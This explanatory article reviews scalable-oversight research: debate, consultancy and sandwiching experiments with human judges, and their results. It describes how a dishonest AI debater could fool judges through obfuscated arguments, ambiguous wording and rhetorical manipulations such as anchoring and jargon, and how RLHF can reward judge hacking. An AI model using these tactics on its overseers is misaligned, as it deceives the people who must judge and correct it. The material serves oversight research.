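# Human-participant experiments as a bottleneck in scalable oversight research

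## What an oversight experiment with human judges is

Scalable oversight is a field of AI safety research that looks for methods that let a supervisor correctly judge the work of a more capable AI system. An oversight experiment with human judges tests such a method on people. Researchers give a person a question the person cannot answer alone, add arguments from someone better informed who may be lying, and record whether the person reaches the right answer.

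The problem comes from how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. This method depends on raters being able to tell good work from bad. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues argue in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) that when raters cannot, RLHF teaches a model to sound truthful whether or not it is. The *Cognitive Science* agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives the example of a model writing code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. A model may even learn judge hacking, which means winning approval by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being correct. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) extends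 the concern to AI systems that do alignment research, which includes many tasks where human approval is no sign of correctness.

### Debate and sandwiching

The best-known proposed remedy is debate, a protocol in which two debaters argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They observed that people can demonstrate some tasks themselves and can at least recognise success in others, such as a robot's backflip. In harder tasks, an answer may have a flaw too subtle for a person to notice. Debate has a second AI point out the flaw and the first one reply, and the exchange continues until the dispute is narrow enough for the human to check.

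In the simplest version, two agents see a question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements. A human then picks the winner, and one agent's gain is the other's loss. The scheme relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which the paper treats as empirical. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes two weeks. The judge hears nothing about beaches or the weather. The debate follows only one branch of the tree of possible arguments, and the hope is that a branch chosen by two strong opponents is good evidence about the rest.

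Irving and his two co-authors also described the idea mathematically, replacing the human judge with a checking procedure H whose running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the question q. A single AI that submits evidence x for checking can settle questions of the form ∃x H(q, x), which make up the complexity class NP. Adding an opponent who can reply with y changes the form to ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), and every further turn adds a quantifier. With perfect play and polynomially many turns, debate can settle any question in the class PSPACE, which includes perfect play in a turn-limited game of Go. The paper rightly calls this an analogy, because human judges can get tired or believe what they want to hear, and H cannot. Experiments are needed to find out whether people are good enough judges. The three had tried an informal version with human players, in which the debaters could see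 a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge could not. They found lying extremely difficult, and left formal experiments to others.

Sandwiching is a way to test oversight methods such as debate. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021, and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) developed it into a research design and reported a first, simplified experiment. The model's ability lies between that of two groups: non-experts, who know less than it does, and domain experts, who have the training to answer the questions correctly without help. In the inner loop, the non-experts must get reliable work out of the model without any input from the experts, including written materials. The experts grade the result only once the non-experts are satisfied with it. In the outer loop, researchers revise the oversight method and repeat the exercise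 until they can say whether methods of that type work and how badly they fail. Cotra's example was whether people with no clinical training could get a language model to give only sound medical advice, with no clinician to ask. In practice, researchers often replace the experts with an existing answer key, as Bowman and colleagues did.

### One question under two protocols

The following trial is invented but uses the rules that Michael and colleagues used. The text is a science-fiction story in which a mechanic called Oda wrecks a mining station's radio, and the question is why. Answer A is that she wants to keep the company from hearing about a rich seam of ore. Answer B, the correct one, is that she wants to keep the crew from hearing that the relief ship is lost. The judge has not read the story and, seeing only the question, gives each answer a 50% probability. The unaided baseline is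 the accuracy of answers given at this stage, without a debate or an adviser, across many judges and questions.

Under consultancy, the judge has one adviser, the "consultant", who has read the story and must defend answer A, which was assigned to him by a coin toss. Each round he may write up to 1,500 characters, including up to 500 of quotation, and the software highlights the quotations so that she knows they are verbatim. He quotes a foreman in an early scene, who says that nobody on the station will see a penny if head office hears of the seam. The quotation is genuine, but he does not mention that Oda was asleep at the time. The judge moves to 70% confidence in A and asks what Oda herself thinks of the company. He replies smoothly with another genuine quotation, and she moves to 80% and stops.

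Her score is log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the probability she finally gave the correct answer and t is the number of times she chose to continue. Because of the logarithm, a judge maximises her expected score by reporting the probability she believes. The small penalty for continuing discourages her from going on until she has seen most of the story. Here p is 0.2 and t is 1, so her score is −2.37. If she had stayed at 50% and stopped immediately, she would have scored −1.

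In a debate on the same question, a second debater who has read the story defends B. Each side gets half the space, 750 characters with 250 of quotation, so the judge still has the same amount to read per round. The debaters write their opening statements without seeing each other's. The software withholds every speech until both are in, because dishonest debaters tend to take longer and the delay would identify them. The first debater uses the foreman's line again. The opponent answers that Oda was asleep, and quotes her saying in the final scene that the crew can last another month if they think somebody is coming. The first debater has no good reply. The judge continues once, then stops at 90% for B and scores −0.20.

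The main difference between the two versions is the informed opponent, so the gap in accuracy between them roughly measures how much the opponent helps. The same judge can't do both versions on the same story, because someone who already knows why Oda wrecked the radio can't judge that story afresh. Michael's team let each participant judge only one question per story. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) showed each participant only one debate in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Such rules keep the data clean but use up judges quickly.

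Comparing debate with the unaided baseline is a more basic test of whether judges do better with the whole procedure than alone. Carro's team made this comparison in each session by asking for the judge's answer and confidence before and after the debate. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used language models as judges and added an upper reference point by letting the judge read the whole text. They would consider it strong evidence for debate if it clearly beat the unaided judge or matched the accuracy of a judge with the text.

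Beating consultancy is the easier test. Because the adviser is assigned the wrong answer exactly half the time, a judge who believes every adviser scores 50%, however knowledgeable the advisers are. Michael's team chose the even split deliberately, to make both answers equally likely at the start and to imitate a worst case of RLHF in which the model argues for falsehoods as readily as for truths. But a real assistant may be right far more often, and Kenton and colleagues concede that consultancy is probably a weak baseline. One alternative is open consultancy, where the adviser argues for whichever answer it believes. A judge who always agrees then does exactly as well as the adviser, which is a much harder score to beat. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of judges who agree too readily with AI advice, uses the open version. A paper that reports only a win over assigned-answer consultancy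 has therefore shown that an opponent helps against an adviser arguing for a false answer, but not yet that debate is worth using.

### Making the judge know less

The researchers who designed these experiments had no AI system broadly beyond human experts, so they had to create a capability gap, a difference in knowledge or skill between the judge and the party being judged. The first way to do this, as in Oda's story, is to hide a text from the judge, which creates what is usually called information asymmetry. Irving and colleagues described it as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". An advantage is that nobody has prior knowledge of an obscure invented story. In 91% of the debates that Michael's team ran, the judge's initial confidence was between 45% and 55%. Researchers can also limit how much of the gap the debaters close. In the human debates, they revealed only 3.5% of the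 story on average.

A judge who hasn't read a text can still follow any argument about it, but a supervisor of very capable AI might be unable to follow the reasoning. Kenton's team raise this objection and expect the gap between supervisor and AI to eventually include mathematics, logic and creativity as well as facts. Judges also have no strong views beforehand on questions such as why a fictional mechanic broke a radio, so the design cannot show how debate affects a judge who starts out convinced of the wrong answer.

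The other way is to choose judges who lack the expertise. Carro's team wrote questions on ten scientific and technological developments, including mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules), and recruited English-speaking non-experts through Prolific, an online service that supplies study participants. About half of the judges began with a false general belief about the topic and half with a true one, so the researchers could test whether debate corrected false beliefs and whether it misled judges who had started with true ones.

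Nobody knows exactly how large the gap is here. Carro and colleagues infer it partly from benchmark scores, which they accept are a limited measure. Some recruits also turn out to know too much, and Bowman's team dropped one of five participants from each of its two tasks for this reason. On exam questions, the dropped participant scored 84% unaided, against 57% for the other four. Without a hidden text, debaters also have no source to look the answer up in and no certified quotations to offer, and a debater defending the true answer may not know why it is true. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a set of slides from 2023, Bowman argued for questions so hard that careful judges with good resources would still need the debaters. He proposed GPQA, a collection of questions written by people with PhD-level training in biology, chemistry or physics, which scientists from other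 fields find hard even with a search engine. Even GPQA leaves out the case that matters most in the long run, in which no human expert could check a debater's arguments.

### What the experimenter measures

Nearly every study reports accuracy, the share of judgments that pick the correct answer, as its main result. Accuracy counts a lucky guess the same as a well-founded judgment, so many experiments also ask judges for a probability and check its calibration. A calibrated judge is right about 70% of the time when she says 70%. The usual measure is expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers group judgments by stated confidence, find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share correct, and average these gaps, giving more weight to groups with more judgments. Michael's team found an error of 0.11 for final judgments in human debates and 0.17 in human consultancies.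 Calibration matters for training a model on such judgments because developers can give less weight to a mistake made with low confidence, but would train on a confident one.

Another measure is how often a dishonest adviser wins. In the same study, judges using consultancy were 74% accurate overall, but dishonest consultants fooled them 40% of the time. Since training would reward whatever wins, the 40% figure bears more directly on judge hacking than the overall accuracy does.

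All of these measures need a correct answer that the experimenter knows and the judge does not. The experiments can therefore only use questions that some human has already answered, although they are meant to inform us about questions that no human can answer. Building the answer key also takes work. The hard subset of QuALITY, the reading-comprehension collection behind Michael's experiment, includes only questions that most readers got wrong in 45 seconds and every reader got right with unlimited time. The key still contains mistakes, so some judges are marked wrong for correct answers. When the debaters rated the official answers afterwards, they found enough doubtful ones that Michael's team put the highest attainable accuracy at about 92.5%.

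### What "bottleneck" means

Writers on oversight use the word "bottleneck" in more than one sense. The 2018 debate paper remarked that "human time is expensive" in the context of training, where people could never judge every debate, so a model would have to learn to predict their verdicts. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI, including limited attention and limited expertise.

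In research on oversight methods, the bottleneck is the step whose duration and cost limit how many ideas researchers can test in a year. Michael's team ran pilots in the autumn of 2022, collected data from February to August 2023, and ended with 413 debates and consultancies on one kind of question. Meanwhile, researchers keep proposing new protocols. AISI listed one, prover-estimator debate, as still needing its first empirical test, and asked for someone to try it with human participants. If a team can devise a variant in a week but needs most of a year to learn whether it helps people, devising variants faster only adds to the number waiting to be tested.

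## What debate studies with human judges have found

### People as debaters

In 2019 no language model could debate well in ordinary English, so Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, proposed that people play all three parts, two debaters and a judge. Social scientists could then run the experiment without any machine learning. Designers of computer interfaces already used a similar method called "Wizard of Oz", in which a hidden person plays the machine, though in the debate experiments nobody would need to hide. When they announced the paper, they wrote that OpenAI was starting this research and hiring full-time social scientists for it.

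Irving and Askell wanted to know whether honesty is the winning strategy for a given task and judge. This is harder to establish than whether honest debaters usually win, because they may win only until their opponents get better at lying. Irving and Askell suggested letting debaters train against each other and keeping the ones who win most, but admitted that a better lie might still exist. They also guessed that debate amplifies the judge's existing strengths and weaknesses. A judge who drops a bias once someone points it out would do better with debaters than alone, while a judge who welcomes any statement that suits her bias would do worse. On this view, debate works only above some threshold of judging ability, and nobody knew whether people were above it.

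Their own trials were informal. In a version of the cat-or-dog game, the debaters could draw rectangles on the hidden photograph, and each could reveal one pixel at the end. The honest player usually won, but the two distrusted the result because a judge could expose a human liar by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible. This is easy for an honest person and hard for a lying one, but it might be no harder for a lying AI than for an honest one. They also staged debates between computer scientists in front of a layperson. In one, about whether the classes of computational problems called P and BPP are probably equal, the judge misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The mistake was easy to correct, but the honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking. In the next debate, they let a judge ask questions throughout.

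### OpenAI's debates and ways to defend a false answer

*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes a longer effort that followed at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. The team started with a conventional plan in which debaters would alternate statements of up to 350 characters, and many workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, would read the transcripts and pick a winner. The team would compare the workers' accuracy after reading a debate with their accuracy before reading anything and after reading a single explanation that might be right or wrong. They dropped this plan, partly because the workers rushed. They then brought in smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate, but the debates still didn't work reliably.

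The team then adopted a different standard, under which judges should find the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read and decide, and everyone involved should feel that lying is a losing strategy. A few debates are enough to show that a set of rules falls well short of this standard, whereas a comparison with a baseline takes many judgments. The team could therefore change the rules quickly and test them mostly among themselves. They learned mainly how debates go wrong, which is hard to compare with the percentages in later studies.

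Most of their questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. They had also tried questions about a text hidden from the judge, but preferred physics because the concepts themselves would be new to the judge.

In the early free-text debates, the dishonest debater could often dodge questions and steer discussion away from the weak parts of his argument. The team responded with a structured format, in which the debaters choose one claim and spend the next round on it alone. This exposed another problem, ambiguous language. In one debate, an iceberg with a large air bubble floats in a full tub. The dishonest debater says that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. This is false because a floating object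 displaces its own weight of water, and air weighs almost nothing, so letting it out leaves the total displacement practically unchanged. But "the iceberg" can mean two things. If it means only the ice, its displacement does increase, because ice moves down into space that the air used to hold open, but this doesn't make the tub overflow. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the tub overflow, but there is no increase. The dishonest debater uses the first meaning when the honest debater attacks the claim about displacement, and the second when she attacks the claim about overflowing. She has 250 characters to explain this to a judge who is still learning what displacement is. The judge can't simply rule against vague statements, because the honest debater makes them too.

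Barnes and colleagues responded with cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of her opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy doesn't know which step she is about to attack, so he has to choose a meaning before he knows which one he will need. In the mathematical version of debate, cross-examination expands the class of problems a judge can settle from PSPACE to the larger class NEXP. Because people can't be copied, the team worked out substitutes for copying in debates between humans. In one, each debater has a partner who leaves the room, later reads the transcript up to the disputed point, and answers in the debater's place.

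Cross-examination did not help with another failure, which Barnes and Christiano (2020) called obfuscated arguments in *Debate update*. A dishonest debater can make an argument so long that neither side knows where the error is. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a huge number that mathematicians know to be a product of smaller primes without knowing which. Suppose the question is whether it has any such factors. The honest debater reports that a standard test shows it does, and offers a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but she can't reliably tell which without factoring the number. The dishonest debater says that her proof also contains an error he can't locate, so the judge hears the same complaint from both debaters.

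Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would fool a judge for long, because the two arguments look so different. But they could apparently build examples that were harder to recognise for every physics question they were studying. The liar picks a supporting claim that is probably true if his answer is right, and has about an even chance of being true if his answer is wrong. He argues that the claim implies his answer, then supports the claim in the same way, and so on. He needn't know which of his claims are false, and his opponent doesn't know either.

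Suppose the finished argument has 1,024 steps, one of them wrong, and the debate halves it ten times until the judge can check a single step. An honest debater who knows where the error is will always reach it, but one who has to guess at each choice will reach it in only one of 1,024 debates on average. Judges can't solve this by distrusting long arguments, because honest arguments are long too. When Barnes and Christiano mapped out honest arguments for two of the puzzles, each had around 30 parts before it was even half written, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a single step to favour the honest side.

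They had no fix. They turned to ways of trusting what a model has learned from data without checking every step, and expected machine-learning experiments or theory to help more with that than experiments on people. AISI still describes the problem as an obstacle for existing protocols that break a question into smaller ones. Prover-estimator debate, which has not yet been tested with people, is a theoretical attempt to overcome it.

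### Three experiments on the same kind of story

Between 2022 and 2023, researchers at New York University (NYU) ran three experiments measuring how often human judges correctly answered questions from QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about short stories. The first two experiments produced null results, and the third produced a positive one.

In the earliest study, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to write the arguments. For each question, one writer argued for the right answer and another for a wrong one, and neither replied to the other. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three quotations. The judges, 194 MTurk workers, had 90 seconds per question and could look at the story, but at about 5,000 words it was too long to read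 in that time. Three workers judged each question, and the released data contain 2,944 arguments, so the experiment produced at least 4,400 judgments.

Workers were least accurate when they had only the story and most accurate when they had the story and the quotations. Adding the arguments had no clear benefit. In a follow-up survey of 91 workers, those who had read the quotations were significantly more accurate than those who hadn't, while reading the arguments made no significant difference. A quarter said they mistrusted the arguments. Parrish and colleagues suspected that arguments would help only if each side had to answer the other.

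In the follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), professional writers wrote rebuttals to the existing arguments. The judges were the 16 best performers from a pilot group of 32, and they had up to five minutes per judgment. With the arguments and rebuttals, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%, and otherwise abstained. With only the story and the quotations, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. Under a second scoring rule, which rewarded abstaining when confidence was below 75%, the gap was similar, with judges right 64.7% of the time with arguments and 66.7% without them. None of these differences was statistically significant. Bad writing is not an obvious explanation, since two readers scored a sample of the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average and rated those for the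 correct answer higher.

Michael and colleagues then changed most of the design. They recruited 19 people to serve as both debaters and judges: 12 undergraduates from the university's debate team, six members of the research team, and a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal reasoning. As in the example about Oda, judges never saw the story but could ask questions. Judges were right in 84% of 154 human debates, compared with 74% of 96 human consultancies (p = 0.04). Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0 for consultancies. By the scoring rule described earlier, judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. Tossing a coin at the start scores −1, which is better than the consultancy average.

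The ten-point gap is uncertain. The published counts and percentages imply a 95% interval of roughly 0 to 21 points, even assuming the sessions were independent. Michael's team acknowledge that they were not fully independent, because the same stories, some of the same questions and the same few people recurred. Judges also differed a lot in skill, and the best two got all 36 of their human debates right. The team devised the consultancy condition only in June 2023, four months after they had started collecting debates, and the set of debaters had changed by then. Their partial controls for this were reasonable, but random assignment from the start would have been better.

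They also looked at the cause of each mistaken verdict. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to make good use of the story, and in 33% the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing her mind. There were only about 25 mistakes under each protocol, so these percentages are rough, but they suggest easy improvements, such as making the judge wait one more round.

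The same judges were no more accurate with debate than with consultancy when GPT-4, a leading model in 2023, did the arguing. They were right in 78% of its 87 debates and 80% of its 76 consultancies. As a consultant, GPT-4 argued unconvincingly for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% when it defended the right one. An opposing debater can add little when judges can already tell that the consultant is wrong. Michael's team expected this result to change as models got better at arguing.

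### Why the later experiment came out differently

Carro and colleagues attribute the change to the short length of the earlier debates and to whether the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. Both probably matter, but the largest difference may be in what each team compared debate with. In both experiments by Parrish and colleagues, judges in the comparison group already had much of what a debate provides, because they saw quotations chosen by advocates of each answer. In the follow-up, these judges answered correctly about three-quarters of the time without reading any arguments. The experiments therefore tested whether argument adds anything to good evidence from both sides. Michael and colleagues compared debate with a single adviser who could leave out whatever hurt his case. They had no condition in which judges saw both sides' quotations without the arguments, and it's quite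 possible that such judges would have done nearly as well as those who saw a debate.

Michael's judges could also say what was confusing them, which is what the layperson in the computer-science debate had needed. They took as many rounds as they wanted and learned the correct answer after each session. They were students and researchers who also took part as debaters, whereas the earlier judges were online workers who read finished texts under a time limit. The questions were harder to settle with one quotation, because the team kept only those that readers had marked as needing more than a sentence or two of context. Because all of this changed at once, nobody can say which change produced the improvement. Apart from comparing debate with consultancy, the team varied only whether the debaters were human or GPT-4, and debate beat consultancy only when they were human.

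### Debaters who exploit the judge's biases

By 2026 models could write debates to order, so the original reason for using human debaters no longer applied. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) used model-written debates to test how susceptible human judges are to judge hacking, a worry that goes back to Irving and Askell. The debates were about four short detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Each side spoke three times, first to set the scene, then to argue, then to rebut. The judge had not read the story and couldn't ask questions.

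The team then rewrote one side's arguments and rebuttals with one of four manipulations and left the other side's speeches unchanged. The manipulations were anchoring, which exploits people's tendency to stick to what they heard first; verbosity, which makes the argument longer; fallacy, which uses bad reasoning such as a false dilemma; and jargon, which adds technical-sounding language without substance. Applying each manipulation to each side of each story in two variants produced 64 debates, and the team added one unmanipulated debate per story. They recruited 400 people through Prolific, had each judge one debate, and excluded 31 who failed a question about the story or read implausibly fast.

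They had preregistered their main hypothesis, that judges would move toward the manipulating side, and fitted a logistic model to test it:

logit P(Y = 1) = α + βX

Y is 1 if the judge chooses side A. X is 1 if side A is manipulating, −1 if side B is, and 0 if neither is. The size of the shift in probability is then

Δ = ½[σ(α + β) − σ(α − β)]

where σ turns log-odds back into a probability. The estimate was 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2 (p = .002). If judges would otherwise split evenly between two suspects, this means that about 59% accuse a suspect when his accuser manipulates them and about 41% do so when the other side does. The manipulations worked for either side, so an honest debater could gain from them too.

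Liu and colleagues could not show that any single manipulation works. Verbosity had the largest estimated effect at 11.1 points (interval −0.8 to 22.3), followed by anchoring at 9.2 (−2.4 to 20.4), jargon at 7.2 (−3.9 to 17.8) and fallacies at 7.1 (−3.9 to 18.0). They planned for only about 80 judges per manipulation, too few to estimate effects of this size precisely. They also found no sign that the four effects differ.

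The team had six language models judge every manipulated debate and kept it only if at least one model moved toward the manipulating side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated it again. Unscreened manipulations might move people less than 8.6 points. But a debater in training would also drop the tricks that fail, and would have far more attempts, so the screened debates may be closer to the case people worry about. A bigger limitation is that the study used only four stories. The interval reflects how much judges vary, and is of little use for estimating how the result would change with other stories.

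The same problem affects the study's most striking secondary result. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The order was fixed within each story, so this compares two stories with two others, and one pair may have been harder. Liu's team nevertheless treat the difference as an effect of speaking order. The two figures also imply that judges were right only about half the time overall. The team had made the task hard by choosing the innocent suspect whom readers of the original story most often blamed, and they did not ask judges for an answer before the debate, so we can't tell from the experiment whether these debates helped.

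Some judges seem to have noticed the manipulation. The 88 who correctly identified the manipulating side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But judges identified that side after giving their verdict, and people may be readier to call a side biased once they have decided against it, so the difference doesn't establish that warning judges would protect them. Judges whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for other explanations. An experiment that told some judges to concentrate on physical evidence could test whether the advice helps.

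### Effect sizes and the range of tasks

The measured effect of debate on human judges' accuracy has usually been between zero and about 15 percentage points, with a wide margin of error. Parrish and colleagues found that judges did two or three points worse with debate, while Michael and colleagues found that they did ten points better. Khan and colleagues (2024), Rahman and colleagues (2025) and Carro and colleagues used both people and models as judges, and in Carro's experiments people went from 41.3% correct before a debate to 57.6% after it (p = .028). Averaging these numbers would be a mistake because one compares debate with quotations, another with a possibly lying adviser, and another with the judge's own first answer.

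Judges can become significantly more accurate and still get many verdicts wrong. Michael's judges came close to the 90% accuracy that Barnes and colleagues had asked for, but they still got about one debate in six wrong, even though the debaters were skilled and could quote from the text. Carro's judges were wrong in more than two cases out of five. The shift that Liu's team produced with rhetoric was about as large as the advantage Michael's team found for debate over consultancy. The tasks were too different to subtract one figure from the other, but a debater who learned to use such rhetoric might undo a good part of what the opponent contributes.

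The tasks are also narrow. The three NYU experiments used short stories from one collection, most of them science fiction, and Liu's team used four detective stories. In all four experiments, judges chose between two answers to a question that someone could settle by carefully reading a few pages. Carro's science questions and OpenAI's physics puzzles are closer to what a supervisor of advanced AI would face, and judges did worse on Carro's questions and performed unreliably on OpenAI's puzzles. Obfuscated arguments also have little room to develop in fiction. An opponent can usually expose a lie about a character's motives by quoting the story, but a debater defending a false conclusion in physics can hide the error where an opponent will never find it. The best result for debate with human judges therefore comes from a task where obfuscated arguments, debate's most serious known weakness,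 would hardly show up.

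## What sandwiching studies have found

Sandwiching gives non-experts more freedom than the debate experiments, which gave judges a fixed procedure and counted how often it led them to the right answer. In the inner loop of sandwiching, non-experts may retrain the model, prompt it, question it or compare its answers. Experts then grade the result by comparing it with the work of a model they have aligned themselves. The goal is a method that non-experts can trust on the first attempt, because no expert could grade a model that knew more than all of them.

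Published studies have kept only part of this design. Bowman and colleagues deliberately made two simplifications. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and an existing answer key replaced the experts, who are expensive and hard to recruit. The team argued that leaving out retraining loses little, since developers could later train the model on any reliable answers participants got from it. They made a bigger concession by showing participants the correct answer after each question, so that they could learn which strategies worked. In the full design, participants would have to learn this without an answer key, which is much of the difficulty. Bowman's team also tested a single method once, without the outer loop of revising it and trying again. Later studies have mostly made similar cuts. They test whether a person with an unreliable AI assistant answers questions better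 than either would alone.

### Chatting with an unreliable assistant

The assistant in Bowman's 2022 experiment was a 52-billion-parameter language model that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful. One set of four-option questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions from high-school to professional level. The other, also with four options, came from QuALITY, a collection of questions about stories, with a five-minute limit so that nobody could read the whole story. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, supplied five people for each set. They answered 100 questions with the model's help and then a different 100 without it. The results leave out the strongest participant in each group, who did better alone than the model did.

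Participants could type whatever they liked. For QuALITY, the model had the story, but in both tasks the software left it to the participant to put the question to the model. A reset button cleared the conversation from the model's memory, which was useful because the model tended to stick to its earlier mistakes. The participant then chose an answer and a level of confidence. Bowman and colleagues reported these accuracies:

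| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 reasoned attempts | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (estimates from other publications) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

On both question sets, people using the model scored about ten points higher than the model's best score on its own. But only four people took part per set, and none were experts. The 90% expert score for MMLU is its creators' guess at how a committee of experts would do.

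The participants' notes suggest that they were checking the model's claims. On MMLU, they asked for definitions before asking for an answer, and asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question after a reset. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations and searched the story for them. Sandwiching is supposed to end with justified confidence, but the participants were still overconfident. The combined vote of the four MMLU participants reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 questions, and was wrong on about one in five of these.

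### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

In *Confirmation bias*, Gabriel Recchia and colleagues propose a less favorable explanation of the MMLU result, which is that participants answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and deferred to the model if they didn't. The team checked Bowman's transcripts to see whether questioning the model had helped. Participants had sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one (p = .013), and they did best when they sent none. Recchia's team found the same pattern in a replication that Bowman's team had run with a stronger model.

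An invented example shows how a person using a model can outscore both the model and herself working alone. She answers 100 questions with four options each. She knows the answer to 40 and guesses on the other 60, getting 15 of them right, so alone she scores 55%. The model alone scores 60%, and it is equally accurate on the questions she knows and the ones she doesn't. If she answers her 40 and copies the model on the rest, she gets 40 + 36 = 76 right.

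The participant scored 16 points higher than the model without detecting any of its errors. She already knew the answers to 16 of the questions it got wrong, so she never needed to ask it about those. She didn't know the answers to the other 24 it got wrong, and she copied its mistakes on all of them, which are the kind of errors scalable oversight is meant to address.

If the person knows a share k of the answers and the model has accuracy m on every kind of question, the pair's accuracy is

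k + (1 − k)m

and its advantage over the model alone is k(1 − m). When the model improves from 60% to 90%, the advantage in the example shrinks from 16 points to 4. If the questions also become harder, so that she knows only 5 of the 100 answers, it shrinks to half a point. Once the model knows everything she knows, the advantage is zero, even if the model still makes many mistakes on the other questions.

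The formula fits Bowman's MMLU numbers well. If people who scored 57.2% alone were guessing at random whenever they didn't know, they knew about 43% of the answers. Deferring to the model on the rest would give the pair 76% accuracy with the model asked directly, or 80% with its best reasoned attempts. The actual figure was 75.4%. The assumptions are crude, since people often half-know an answer, but participants could have reached this score without catching the model in an error. For QuALITY, the same calculation gives between 72% and 77%, and the actual figure was 76.8%. Recchia's team doubt that the strategy explains QuALITY, where participants had no time to read the story, and they found no link there between accuracy and conversation length.

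The message counts are weaker evidence than the arithmetic, because hard questions lead to both longer conversations and more wrong answers. Conversation length and wrong answers would therefore be correlated even if every message helped. Recchia's team claims only that deferring may explain some of the gain.

### Two experiments on questions people could rarely answer

Recchia's team then ran experiments with participants who knew little about the subjects being tested. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban (an artificial language), and each had two possible answers. The team arranged the questions so that the model was right on three out of four, and told participants that it was usually but not always right.

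In the first experiment, 192 people from Prolific each answered four questions before and after a conversation with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. The longer version of *Confirmation bias* reports that they were right 55% of the time unaided and 71% after the conversation. Copying the model's direct answers would have given them 75%, significantly better than they did (p = .007). Half of them had also read the model's arguments for both answers, much like a one-round debate. Reading the arguments gave no significant overall benefit, although an unplanned analysis found that it made people more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong.

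Each participant had one such question, and 72 of the 192 answered it correctly, which is worse than tossing a coin. The team read those 72 conversations and found that in 20 of them the model had supported the correct answer this time. In 40, the participant had drawn contradictions out of the model, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. So participants caught the model's error by questioning it in roughly a fifth of the cases where it made one. The team point out that looking for contradictions would not work against a model that deceives competently.

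The second experiment gave people much more time and access to the web. The team hired 106 freelancers through Upwork, a marketplace for contract work, and gave them 48 questions each over several weeks. Domain experts helped prepare the questions and verified the answers, but did not grade the participants' work. Of the studies described here, this one is the closest to a sandwiching experiment with a real expert standard.

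For each question, participants read an answer that GPT-4 had chosen and argued for, then researched it online for about 20 minutes without using any other AI. Half of them also got a list of points to look up, written by GPT-4. This group scored 73% and the others 74% (p = .19), about what they would have scored by copying GPT-4 every time. Given such close scores, the list is unlikely to have raised accuracy by more than a point or two on these questions. It may just have been a poor list, since experts thought only 39% of its suggestions for the questions GPT-4 got wrong would lead a non-expert towards the correct answer.

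Participants stated their confidence before seeing GPT-4's answer, after reading it, and after doing their own research. On average, the research raised their confidence in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though by less than when it was right. Many took the absence of contradiction as confirmation. On a legal question, one participant felt there was "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

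Recchia's team call this confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. Over enough questions, people who weighed the evidence well would lose confidence in wrong answers on average, because research should sometimes expose the error, even though a search that finds no contradiction can justify slightly more confidence. These participants gained confidence in wrong answers, which supports the team's interpretation. However, GPT-4 was wrong on only 12 of the 48 questions, and the web pages on those 12 may have misled anyone who read them.

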